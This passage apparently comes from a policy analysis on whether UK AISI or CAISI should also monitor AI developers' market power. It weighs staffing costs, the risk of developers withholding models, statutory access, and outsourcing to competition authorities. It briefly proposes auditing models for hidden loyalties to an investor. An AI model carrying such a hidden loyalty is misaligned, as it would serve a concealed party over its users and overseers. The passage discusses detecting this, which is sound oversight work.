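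At IFP's $350,000 per post, twelve people would cost $4.2 million a year. IFP's allowances for overheads, contractors and computing power would bring the total to about $5.5 million. This team would need less computing power than evaluators do, but it would have to buy company records, shipping data and satellite images. British salaries are lower, so the same team would probably cost less in London.

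For UK AISI, $5.5 million would be about 6% of its present budget, but it would be more than a third of CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding. Moving four evaluators to the new team would take less than 4% of UK AISI's technical staff, but around 12% of CAISI's if it has about 33 people. If CAISI took on power monitoring without new money, it would run noticeably fewer model tests.

UK AISI has a milder version of this problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the institute to expand in several directions but warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. They would keep it out of work that others could do just as well, such as funding research. By that standard, the institute should be wary of estimating chip sales, which Epoch AI already does, but testing whether a ministry could change its AI supplier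 would be a good use of its staff.

### Why developers might withdraw

A more serious problem, which money wouldn't solve, is that testing depends largely on developers' goodwill. A developer may be less willing to share an unreleased model with a body that also publishes reports on the developer's power.

A Commons committee raised this dependence in May 2024, during the institute's first year, when it expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, as Research Professional News reported. The danger became clearer in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the American government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's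 AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) describes the models released on 22 September as the second case in a month in which Anthropic had not submitted a model.

The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. American officials had said they wanted to make sure their own systems were secure first. On that account, UK AISI did nothing to provoke the request, so avoiding awkward subjects would not have protected it. But the episode also shows that the institute could easily lose all early access.

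Developers that give evaluators access to their models learn about vulnerabilities they can fix before an attacker finds them. Beaumont attributes developers' continued cooperation to the quality of the evaluations, and Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both list vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in their recent models. A report that a company's market share has reached 60% would not help the company fix anything, and it might give a competition authority a reason to investigate.

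A displeased developer could restrict the institute's access without ending their agreement. It could send a model three days before release instead of three weeks, keep the filters on, or hide the model's reasoning. The institute would then publish weaker results, and outsiders might never learn why. Fear of this could also affect the power reports, because an institute that soon needed a model from a company would have a reason to postpone a damaging estimate of that company's power.

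### Could an institute do both?

A legal right to test models would reduce UK AISI's dependence on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that this cooperation and access to talent have made the institute's work possible. A statute could replace some of the cooperation by requiring a company to provide a model and documents by a certain date.

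However, a statute is much less useful for getting the informal help that improves a test. A developer's engineers can explain why a model fails at a task or suggest a better scaffold, but they could easily follow the law without doing either. A British law also couldn't stop the American government from telling American companies not to share their models abroad. The reply is therefore stronger for CAISI, whose government has authority over most of the leading developers, than for UK AISI.

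Another reply is that CAISI has measured adoption and kept developers' cooperation. It published figures on the adoption of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models in 2025, and still reached new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

But the adoption figures concerned Chinese companies and the agreements were with their American rivals, so Google had no reason to resent a report that few people were using a Chinese model. The record would be much better evidence if CAISI had published an estimate of Google's market power and Google had then signed. It is also weak evidence of whether an institute could criticise its own government. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's chosen leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing model assessments. Assessments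 of two Chinese models did appear in July, so the ban was either partial or brief.

An institute could try to separate the two jobs, with different staff, separate computer systems and a written rule about what each team may see. That might reassure developers about their secrets, but it wouldn't make them happier about the published findings, because both teams would still report to the same director.

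### Three places to put the work

Building the whole team inside an institute would bring the people who test models close to those who study contracts. If an accountant found that one investor had gained control of a developer, an evaluator could test the developer's models for loyalty to that investor the same week. But it would also put the most strain on developers' cooperation, require the institute to recruit in four unfamiliar professions, and leave the monitor exposed to whoever controls the institute. UK AISI's closeness to ministers helps when the institute wants them to act on a test result, but would be a disadvantage if it had to report on their use of AI.

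Secondments would solve some of the recruitment problem. The Civil Service Commission lists secondments and highly specialist skills among its exceptions to normal hiring. For the United States, IFP mentions staff loans from partner agencies, sometimes at no cost to the borrower. It also mentions the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and state governments. IFP considers these measures piecemeal and not enough even for a limited version of the centre.

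Secondments might be enough to fill five specialist posts. An economist on loan from a competition authority would bring training and experience, but usually not the authority's confidential files. The economist would also return to the authority after a year or two, and might hesitate to publish something that embarrassed it. Secondments would therefore work better for designing the indicators than for maintaining them.

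The remaining option is to put the monitor elsewhere and have the institute supply only findings about models. A competition authority could study markets and compute, and a government auditor could study deployments. The institute would run switching tests, estimate private leads, audit models for hidden loyalties and test whether officials notice an AI system's mistakes. IFP notes that American agencies can already buy evaluation work from the centre under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency pay another for services.

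This wouldn't entirely protect the institute's access. A developer that knew its results might reach a competition authority could still become more cautious or insist on an agreement that forbids sharing them. The outside monitor would also need at least one or two people who understand model testing well enough to ask for the right test and notice when the results don't answer the question.

Even so, this arrangement looks best for most of the work. It needs the fewest new staff at the institute, leaves the judgement about a developer's power to a body that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, and uses the evaluators for tests that few other public bodies can run. The institute could start by lending the monitor two evaluators for a year. They would cost about $700,000 at IFP's rate, and the institute would learn fairly quickly whether developers reacted.
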